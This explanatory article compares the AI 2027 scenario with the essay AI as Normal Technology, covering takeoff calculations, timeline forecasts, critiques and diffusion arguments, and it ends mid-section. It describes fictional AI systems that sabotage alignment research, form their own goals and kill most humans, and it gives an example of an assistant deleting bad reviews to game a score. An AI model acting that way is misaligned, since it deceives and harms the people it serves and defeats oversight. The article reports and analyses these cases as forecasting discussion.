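# AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: how two forecasts framed the AI debate of 2025

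## What are AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology?

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* are two long forecasts about artificial intelligence, published within two weeks of each other in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which an American company automates its own AI research and, by the end of 2027, has AI that surpasses people at every mental task. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet and expect its effects on society to take decades. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that these were the two most widely discussed frameworks for thinking about where AI is going, and acknowledged that the gap between them might unsettle people.

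### The scenario

*AI 2027* has five named authors and went online on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. According to The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, volunteered to rewrite the drafts in a livelier style. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he calls the project a "promised sequel".

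The earlier work was Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, posted in August 2021, which covered the years 2022 to 2026. When he introduced *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo wrote that he had meant to continue the essay's predictions up to human-level AI but "chickened out". On the *AI 2027* website, the AI Futures Project team credits the essay with foreseeing chain-of-thought (models writing out intermediate steps before they answer), inference scaling (using more computing power when answering), sweeping controls on AI chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The team concedes that the essay got many other things wrong.

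In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor call the 2021 essay's predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and those about its social effects "overall not directionally correct". They report that Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast conversation with one of them. *AI 2027* makes both kinds of prediction, and if the 2021 essay is any guide, readers have more reason to trust those about the models than those about governments, employers and voters.

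In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Lifland described how AI 2027 was written. He produced a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined in the middle of that year. Dean, working part-time, handled computing power and security. The team started from the present day and repeatedly asked what would happen next, then scrapped the result and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, four-hour games for 8 to 14 players that begin in the scenario's April 2027. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the players, along with congressional staffers and journalists.

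In the preface to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that very few people had tried to describe any plausible path through the arrival of superhuman AI, and that they wanted to fill that gap. They were writing for a wide audience. Lifland thinks a scenario feels more urgent than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it. The team also invited disagreement, offering $2,500 for a good rival scenario and $100 to anyone who found an error.

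On the website, the story runs beside a panel of figures that change as the reader scrolls. Research supplements forecast when the milestones will arrive, how quickly they will follow one another, how much computing power companies will have, how secure those companies will be and what goals AI systems might acquire. Lifland told AXRP that the computing forecasts came early and went more or less straight into the text. He said the timeline forecasts came late, when shifting the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, and mainly set out reasoning that the authors already had.

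Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for machine intelligence at the human level. An example would be a single system that could do any office job, from payroll to legal drafting, as well as the person who holds it now. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Chess programs already beat every grandmaster, but only at chess. A superintelligence would also have that kind of lead in physics, negotiation and writing advertisements.

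Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Takeoff is the period between the automation of AI research and superintelligence, and people argue mostly about how long it would last. If it lasted nine months rather than twenty years, it could start and finish between two annual national budgets.

AI 2027 argues that companies are using their models for AI research because whichever of them automates that work will pull ahead of its competitors. At some point, a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of its best engineer, much faster and in many copies. Recursive self-improvement will then lead to superintelligence within about a year, according to a calculation in a supplement. The team predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that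 of the Industrial Revolution, and they think society is nowhere near ready for it.

Much then depends on alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour match the values and intentions of the people it serves. For example, a shopkeeper who wants happier customers might tell an assistant to raise the shop's review scores. If the assistant quietly deletes the bad reviews, it is misaligned, because it has raised the scores without making customers happier.

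In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superintelligence in December. China steals one of OpenBrain's models early that year and stays only months behind. Then OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that their newest system is sabotaging alignment research, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story has two endings from here. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on, and in 2030 misaligned AI systems, by then in charge of nearly everything, kill almost all humans with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and its systems turn out to be aligned. Lifland admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with this second ending. He and his coauthors tried for a while to write a version in which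 humanity did not depend on a two- or three-month pause being long enough, but they could not find geopolitical assumptions for it that seemed realistic.

The preface to AI 2027 claimed only that superintelligence could plausibly arrive by the end of the decade, although the title can be misread as a prediction that it would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been the authors' modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. The median can be later than the mode when something can happen much later than expected but only slightly earlier. For example, more house sales may close in the eighth week than in any other, but half may still be open in the twelfth because some take many months. Kokotajlo's median was about 2027 when the writing began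 and had moved later by publication. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031. Both continued to change after publication.

The AI 2027 team knew that individual events in the story were less likely than its general course. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the AI systems acquire. Any specific guess would have been improbable, but the team preferred a definite claim that others could dispute to a vague one.

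### The essay

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) has a plainer form, an argument in four parts on the speed of change, the work left to people, the risks and the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor put no numerical probabilities on their predictions and say they are describing what they think is the median outcome. The newsletter version runs to more than 15,000 words.

Narayanan is a professor of computer science, and Kapoor was a doctoral candidate at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in 2024. That September they published *AI Snake Oil*, a book about inflated claims for AI and the flawed research that contributes to them. They also wrote a newsletter of the same name. The book and newsletter dealt with AI's present and near-term effects, while "AI as Normal Technology" looks further ahead. The essay drew much more attention than anything else either of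 them had done, so they renamed the newsletter after it and began turning it into a book, planned for 2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* for *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms*, a symposium the Knight First Amendment Institute held at Columbia University on 10 and 11 April 2025. The institute works on free speech and wanted an audience from government, industry and civil society. The essay is dated 15 April, twelve days after *AI 2027*, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that the timing was a coincidence and that the symposium fixed their publication date. The institute's *Call for Abstracts* is consistent with this. It gave the April dates and announced a preparatory workshop for November 2024, more than four months before *AI 2027* went online.

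The central distinction in AI as Normal Technology is between deployment and diffusion. Deployment makes an AI capability available to users. Diffusion is the social process by which people and organisations adopt a technology and change how they work to make use of it. A school can deploy an AI model in one morning by giving every teacher an account. Diffusion will take longer, because some teachers will never log in, others will need a year to learn what the tool is good for, and the examiners may take ten years to change the examinations.

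Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a long causal chain connects gains in AI capability to effects on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. They therefore expect transformative effects to take decades, because products, habits and institutions each change at their own pace. The long chain also gives individuals, firms and governments many opportunities to shape those effects. They expect this to hold even if AI systems learn to improve themselves, because many limits on what such systems can do are external and cannot be removed by better technical design. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

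On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize control, which means limiting the harm an AI system can do whether or not it is aligned. Banks similarly require two signatures on a large transfer to limit the harm a dishonest clerk can do, without having to know which clerks are honest. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should control in this way, without drastic policy or a scientific breakthrough. They describe their thesis as a prescription as well as a prediction.

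The word "normal" has caused Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote AI as Normal Technology, about as much trouble as the date in the title of AI 2027 has caused that forecast. They do not use it to mean minor or predictable. The essay's second sentence gives electricity as an example of a normal technology, and their later guide to the essay, published in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, places their expectations for AI's effect on jobs toward the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the question. They point out that the harm some people have suffered from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, and that the AI manipulation of elections many had forecast did not materialise. They also reject the idea that their case needs AI progress to stall. They had predicted slow effects even from fast-improving models, so they found it strange that interest in the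 essay rose when the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor admit that *AI as Technology* would have been a more accurate title for *AI as Normal Technology*. They kept "normal" to distance themselves from people who treat AI as an exception to everything known about earlier inventions. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend one another's work, thinks the label could become a catchphrase, partly because people will misread it and then have to argue about what it means.

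The two documents differ in form because their authors disagree on how much anyone can know about the future. People from the AI 2027 side often ask Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they reply that it will look much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they decline to write a scenario because they think the answer depends on choices that people and institutions have yet to make. In their view, a detailed story about those years makes sense only to someone who already believes that the technology will determine the outcome. The AI 2027 team considers this refusal a weakness of the AI as Normal Technology framework.

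## How does AI 2027 get from automated coding to superintelligence within a year?

In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over AI research and get better at it. *AI 2027* estimates that human researchers without AI help would need more than a century to get from a superhuman coder to a superintelligence. In the story, AI systems make the same progress in nine months, because they start at 5 times the human pace and end at 2,000 times.

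### From March to December 2027

In AI 2027, AI systems program well enough by early 2026 that the fictional company OpenBrain improves its software about 1.5 times as fast as its staff could alone. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. By August, OpenBrain has an AI that can do the best human researcher's whole job. By November it has one that is far better at research than any person, and by December it has a superintelligence. The public sees little of this, because the systems inside the company are often months ahead of its products.

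The systems also become more misaligned as they become more capable. Early versions sometimes act against OpenBrain's wishes, while later ones have settled goals of their own. After the safety researchers' memo leaks, the committee of officials and executives has to choose between racing and slowing down.

In the race ending, the misaligned systems design successors that share their goals instead of OpenBrain's. Governments and businesses hand over more and more decisions, since a country that kept people in charge would fall behind one that did not. In 2028, robots begin building more robots on a large scale, and the United States and China make a deal to end their rivalry by producing new chips that will run only AI with jointly approved goals. Both countries' systems are misaligned, so the deal protects only the AI systems' interests. The systems wait until they are sure they can survive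 without people, then kill almost everyone in 2030.

The slowdown ending has a similar deal, but there the American AI is aligned and only the Chinese one is not. OpenBrain has only a few months to test its safer systems, so nobody there can be confident beforehand that they will act as intended. Lifland told AXRP that even this ending may leave a great deal of power with a few people.

Both endings depend on the speed of the takeoff, because a slower one would give the committee more than a few months to work with. Lifland said that the takeoff forecast came late in the writing but affected how far apart the authors placed the milestones. They then fixed the story's dates but kept adjusting the forecast, so the two differ by a few months.

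### The four milestones

In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and estimate what would follow. They also assume that the company gets no additional computing power for training, so all progress has to come from better software. They focus on software because it improves fastest. A company can use a better algorithm in its next training run, but it has to wait for a factory to produce a better chip in quantity.

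AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as an AI company's best coder. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, using 5 percent of its computing budget. People would still decide which experiments to run. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of a researcher's work, including those decisions.

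A superintelligent AI researcher is as numerous and as fast, but much more skilled. Measured in doublings, its lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median one. If the best researcher is worth three median colleagues, this AI is worth nine of the best. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professional in every cognitive task.

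| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast (80% interval) | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% interval) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 (1.5 to 10), plus a 15% chance of 0 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
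| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | | 2,000 |

To estimate the human-only years, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that the company's human staff must make the next advance without its new AI, but with the same chips. The AI R&D progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 5, a company makes five weeks of human-only progress in one week.

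The figure of about one year is the middle of a very wide range. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent interval for superintelligence runs from three months after the superhuman coder to some time after 2100. They think the top of their range for the last step, a million years, is probably too high. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there is too little evidence to settle the matter by extrapolation.

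### Where the human-only years come from

The first figure, four years, is a weighted guess based on what a superhuman coder might still be unable to do. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that it could already do research about as well as the best human. They give a 25 percent chance that it would lack skills the company could teach with new training exercises and no extra computing power, which would take people about two years. They give a 30 percent chance that the missing skills would need much more computing power until algorithms improved, and a 30 percent chance that they would require a scientific discovery, such as how to learn from far fewer examples than today's models need. They allow about five years for each of these last two cases.

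Kokotajlo and Lifland derive the 19 years from the total amount of research that people have done. They assume that each doubling of this total makes AI labour more valuable by a fixed factor. They estimate that, at the 2025 rate, it takes about ten years of research to produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher and five more to match the best one, so the total grows by half, from 10 years' worth to 15. The next gap is defined as twice as large, so the total has to grow by half two more times, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 years. They also work through a case in which going from median to best takes ten years instead of five, which turns the 19 years into 60.

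Superintelligence is about one and a half further jumps of the same size away. Ideas are assumed to become harder to find, so each jump needs more research than the one before, and the estimate comes to 95 years without any speedup in research. The forecast reaches superintelligence quickly only because research is projected to speed up by more than the difficulty grows.

Forecasters disagree about how much AI improves as research accumulates. Kokotajlo and Lifland's numbers imply that when the total amount of research doubles, the value of AI labour doubles about four times. Tom Davidson, who published an influential economic model of takeoff in 2023, originally estimated two doublings but had lowered his estimate to 1.2 by 2025. Any figure above 1 means that improvements come faster and faster, but 1.2 is close enough to 1 that a small error could change the conclusion, and the figure falls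 as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that this misses abilities that older methods could never reach, however much computing power they used. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, could study for billions of years without catching up with the best chess program. Davidson doubles his figure to allow for new abilities, but they think he should raise it further. The objection is reasonable, but it does not show how much further, so multiplying by four instead of two is largely a judgement.

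### Why coding 100 times faster speeds up research only 5 times

AI research is a cycle in which someone thinks of an experiment, writes the code, runs it on many chips and works out what the results mean. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make the coding about 100 times faster, since the agents are quick, numerous and as good as the best human coder. Research as a whole would speed up by less than that, because the experiments would still take as long to run and people would still have to think about the results.

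Fast coding does shorten the waiting, mainly by letting the company use its chips better. If a company now gave its best team all of its chips instead of a fifth of them, the team might work only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With instant code, the team could work about 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that being able to concentrate chips on the most important project would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast.

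They expect another factor of 1.2 to 2 from redesigning experiments to be smaller, and another 1.2 to 2 from catching bugs early and stopping failed runs. More elaborate experiments that test several things at once add a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. But the agents are copies of one another and may share blind spots, which could reduce the gain by up to a fifth. Multiplying these estimates gives 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5 and call it a guess.

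For the superhuman AI researcher, multiplying the factors in the same way gives 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland reject this number because it "feels too high", and get their figure of 25 from surveys instead.

One of Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey-based estimates of the speedup starts by imagining that the whole staff works 30 times as fast with the same chips, so each person has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. From informal polls of researchers, they estimate that this shortage would cut progress per hour of thought to 22 percent of its usual rate, so research would go about 7 times as fast. They raise this figure for the AIs' extra copies and higher skill, lower it for their shared blind spots, and reach 26 times. Their other estimate starts from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies and comes to 24 times.

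Both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for replacing ordinary researchers with the best ones, so they don't independently confirm each other. That factor comes from a survey of eight of the authors' friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the survey result is too high or too low, it skews both estimates in the same direction.

The survey also supports the larger multipliers. The median respondent estimated that a company whose researchers all had the best "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose researchers all had median taste. A superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between median and best. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. A further factor of 8 raises it to 2,000.

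Kokotajlo and Lifland also use taste to answer an objection based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one part of a job takes a tenth of the time and never gets faster, the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast. They reply that this holds only if the job stays the same. An oil company with a better geologist needs fewer wells, even if its drills are no faster. Similarly, an AI that picked better experiments would learn more from each one. The reply is sound, but it covers only limits inside the laboratory, and Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on limits outside it. It also assumes that AI taste can go far beyond the human range, where there are no measurements.

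### What the compounding does

Kokotajlo and Lifland used a computer simulation that draws values from their ranges. A much simpler calculation, which is not theirs and uses only their central values, shows where the one-year result comes from. Suppose a step takes H human-only years of work, and the multiplier rises geometrically from m₀ to m₁ as the work gets done, so that each equal share of the work raises it by the same percentage. The calendar time for the step is then

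H(1 − m₀/m₁) / (m₀ ln(m₁/m₀))

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the step from coder to researcher, H is 4 and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. The time is 4 × 0.8 divided by 5 × 1.61, or about 0.40 years.

| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar years as it rises | Calendar years if it stays at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
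| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 3.8 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 19.0 |
| Total | 118 | | 0.86 | 23.6 |

The total is a little over ten months. The simulation's medians for the three steps are similar, at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. Its median for the whole takeoff is longer, about 13 months, because any step could be very slow.

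AI 2027 expects AI to finish the longest step, which would take people 95 years, in about two months, because the multiplier is in the hundreds by then. If the multiplier stayed at 5, that step would take 19 years and all three steps more than 23, so a company could automate all of its coding and still be decades from superintelligence. If the multiplier rose to 25 and stopped there, the three steps would take about five years. The one-year takeoff requires every new system to raise the multiplier again, and the evidence for the higher values is the weakest in the forecast.

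The AI 2027 team asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch for independent estimates, and they expected a slower takeoff. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years for the step from coder to researcher, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. For the step to a superintelligent researcher, three of them gave a full year instead of 0.3. They also thought people alone could complete this second step in 11.5 years, while Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated 19. They apparently considered the research easier but expected AI to speed it up much less. By their medians, a superintelligent AI researcher would still arrive only about a year and a half after the superhuman coder.

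### When the superhuman coder arrives

A separate supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (2025), covers the starting date of March 2027. In it, Lifland and Jurkovic rely heavily on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability. In March 2025, the longest horizon at 80 percent reliability was 15 minutes.

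Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler model extends this trend. They assume the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months and estimate when it will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Their more complex model starts from RE-Bench, a set of difficult AI research tasks, and estimates when AI will match the best people on it. It then adds time for whatever the test leaves out, such as working in very large codebases or without clear feedback.

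Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median of 2027 with the simpler model. With the more complex one, Lifland got 2028 and Jurkovic 2027. After allowing for factors outside the models, such as politics and the economy, Lifland chose 2030 and Jurkovic 2028. Three FutureSearch forecasters chose 2033.

Lifland and Jurkovic got matching results from the simpler model, even though Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years on METR's tests and Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. This difference had so little effect partly because they gave probabilities of 45 and 40 percent, respectively, to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 4, and infinitely many fit into 45 months. On that curve, the horizon passes every possible requirement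 by the end of 2028.

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model that focused on this curve. The curve becomes infinite on a date that does not depend on where it starts, so an AI with a horizon of a few nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon at the same time as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. A curve with this property could still be right, but titotal found little reason to choose it. Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested that people need less additional skill to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. But titotal doubted that this holds for AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer of them for long projects.

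The critique also found that the model fitted the past badly. Both forecasters' central curves missed much of METR's data once the curves included AI's effect on research. When run backwards over past years, the model implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by much more than Jurkovic's own estimate of 3 to 30 percent. Another curve with the same number of parameters fitted the data equally well and gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030 instead of an infinite one.

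Some of the presentation was misleading too. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores that pointed to 2026, but their simulation used date ranges they chose by judgement. A graph the team shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward and agreed to correct several mistakes. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they challenged critics to produce a better forecast. They first said the corrections would not change their overall median much, then added that the corrections might change it a lot. Lifland later told AXRP that he accepted some of the specific criticisms but found the critique too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

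Lifland also defended faster-than-exponential growth. He argued that AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so its time horizon must at some point become infinite, which cannot happen under ordinary exponential growth. This is a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually, but not by any particular date. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and have the time horizon become infinite in 2045. Lifland replied that this problem is unavoidable until forecasters agree on which trend to extend. The lack of a better method does not make a date in 2027 more certain, though it is fair to ask critics for one.

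Lifland had already revised the models in May 2025, which moved his medians to 2029 and 2030. He and Jurkovic later disclosed a bug in how the original code estimated AI's effect on research speed before the superhuman coder arrives. In one example, AI halfway to that milestone should have made research 1.87 times as fast, but the code used 3.06. The bug had moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder about nine months earlier.

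The critique did not examine the takeoff model, but a later starting date affects that model too. Lifland explained that if the superhuman coder arrives early, AI is probably gaining a lot of ability from each unit of research and computing power, so the steps after it should also be quick. A late arrival would suggest smaller gains and slower steps.

### How the AI Futures Model changed the calculation

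In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both supplements with a single simulation in three stages. The first stage predicts when an "automated coder" could replace a company's entire coding staff. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder, which must also be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The second stage covers how AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human's, and the third covers what happens once AI does all the research.

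The new model moved the forecast for full coding automation about three to five years later. With Lifland's central values, the old time-horizon model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was faster than exponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the change mostly to better modelling and less to new evidence about AI.

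About two of the five years come from giving AI less credit for speeding up research before it can do all the coding. Part of that correction accounts for diminishing returns, since researchers use up the easy ideas first. The old timelines model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. Lifland told AXRP that an AI that could speed up today's research a million times would achieve very little in a laboratory whose algorithms were already close to perfect. *Takeoff Forecast* had avoided this mistake, because it estimates that humans working without AI would need more years for each successive step.

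Slower expected growth in computing power and staff accounts for about another year. The old model treated labour as the only input to software progress, and including the computing power that experiments use adds roughly another year. The remaining year comes from revised estimates, mostly of how quickly time horizons grow.

The link between time horizons and full automation remained a weak point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to set the requirement for an automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers, and preferred the second.

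In AI 2027's takeoff model, better research taste can keep the loop accelerating without more chips or better coding if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. When software becomes ten times as efficient, the resulting gain in taste multiplies research effort by 10 to the power M. The next tenfold gain in efficiency requires the accumulated stock of research to grow by a factor of 10 to the power β. The loop accelerates if M is greater than β.

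In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, each takes 1.2 times as long, using its central values and with research taste as the only source of progress. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take less than ten months at a ratio of 0.7 and about six and a half years at 1.2. The change comes mostly from a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The team based this estimate on how fast AI has passed through the human range in other skills, and nobody had directly measured its progress in research taste.

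The new model still allows for a fast takeoff. Doublings speed up in 38 percent of its simulations, and 17 percent are at least as aggressive as the AI 2027 model. The company can also acquire more chips in the new model, which shortens the slower cases. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 60 percent chance that it would do so within three. The team has changed its dates several times since then, and by November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

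## Why does the normal-technology view expect change to take decades?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if an AI company built a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, people elsewhere would still have to turn its discoveries into products, learn to use them and rearrange their work around them. They expect this to take decades because it did with electricity, and because they already see similar delays with AI.

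### The four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their framework from diffusion-of-innovations theory, which social scientists use to study how new technologies and practices spread. The theory separates invention, innovation and diffusion. They explain in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that they divide diffusion into two stages, which makes four in total. Individuals first learn to use a product, and then organisations and institutions change around it.

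| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention (new methods) | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Innovation (products) | AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare work done with and without the product | The last stretch of product development; the gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
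| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A language model can write code, but a programmer also needs an editor that gives the model the right files and lets the programmer review each change before accepting it. People who have never programmed can use a good editor to make simple apps, once they learn what to ask for and how to spot a bad result. In the last stage, a dental practice might have its own booking system instead of renting the one that every other practice uses. Software companies would then need a new way to make money, and lawmakers might have to decide who is liable when a home-made system loses patients' records. A better language model would do little to speed up either change.

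The last stage is also the least predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect individuals to change their habits slowly but fairly steadily, while reforms that need many parties to agree can stall for decades. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems caused by not modernising it have become obvious.

Slow adoption can delay the earlier stages too. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If so, developers can't make better products until people use the current ones.

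### From a capable model to a reliable product

Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in methods as a "ladder of generality", where each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. The earliest machines needed new hardware for each task. Programmable computers needed only new instructions, machine learning replaced many of those instructions with examples, and a language model often needs only a request in plain English. The top rung might be an AI that could do any job without anyone having to develop a product for it.

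*AI as Normal Technology* accepts that some tasks, such as translation and board games, now take far less effort to automate, but it doesn't see the same trend where mistakes have serious consequences and the task is hard to simulate. Its main example is the self-driving car, which improves through a loop. Cars collect data on the road, engineers use it to improve the software, and the better software can handle harder roads. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself, improved through a similar loop. In *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman contrasts AlphaZero's three hours of learning with the 20 years that the self-driving car company Waymo needed.

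AlphaZero could lose any number of games without hurting anyone, but a company that put a million unproven self-driving cars on the road would kill people. Developers therefore have to expand their driving in rounds, each only as much larger than the last as is safe. Suppose a developer has to go from a thousand miles of driving to a billion and can safely drive ten times as far in each round as in the one before, which takes six rounds. If each round takes three years of driving, analysis and negotiation with regulators, the process takes 18 years, and faster chips would hardly shorten it.

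This argument is weaker for coding, which is where AI 2027 begins. A computer can often run a program and check the result in seconds, and a failed test harms nobody. Learning to code is therefore more like AlphaZero's training than Waymo's, except when the code is put to use where mistakes can hurt people, such as in hospital equipment.

Even when mistakes are less dangerous than a car crash, a product has to work nearly every time. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably. An assistant that books a holiday in 20 steps and gets each step right 97 percent of the time would complete the booking without a mistake only about 54 percent of the time. The Mozilla Foundation's *In 2025, AI adoption will continue to lag innovation* gives an example from medicine. AI has long been able to transcribe conversations,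 but clinicians have had trouble using it to take patient notes because it sometimes invents things.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that much of the work of product development remains even as models improve. Social media companies use machine learning to choose which posts people see, but their programmers still had to write perhaps a million lines of code around it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical response to their essay, disputes this with the example of Claude Code, an AI programming tool that has written about 90 percent of its own code. This is good evidence that AI can do much of the programming, but developers still have to find out what users need and where the product fails, which can take longer than writing the code.

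### What a bar exam leaves out

A high test score can make an AI system look closer to doing professional work than it is, because the test may not measure the real-world ability that people take it to measure. The extent to which a test does so is called its construct validity. Researchers have reported that AI can pass the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass before they can practise, but Narayanan replies that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

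In a 2024 paper with Peter Henderson, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished legal tasks that mainly process information, such as summarising or searching documents, from those that need creativity, reasoning or judgement, such as writing a brief. An examiner can mark a multiple-choice answer instantly, but two experienced lawyers may disagree about whether a brief would persuade a particular judge. The bar exam is a better test of people than of AI because a person who passes has usually picked up other skills, such as noticing when a client has left something out, while a model can have the legal knowledge without those skills.

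Newman thinks the tasks that are easiest to test tend to be the least like professional work. He also thinks AI researchers overestimate the technology's practical impact because they pay so much attention to benchmarks. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that relies on test scores alone, though it doesn't establish how long AI will take to acquire the missing skills. Lifland and Jurkovic partly allowed for this problem by adding time for the work that RE-Bench leaves out.

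### The sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-documented example of a misleading test result is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The medical records software company Epic Systems developed it. Stanford's *Flying in the Dark* recounts that University of Michigan researchers tested the tool on data from 30,000 patients at the university's hospital and found that it missed about two thirds of sepsis cases. It also raised an alert for nearly one patient in five.

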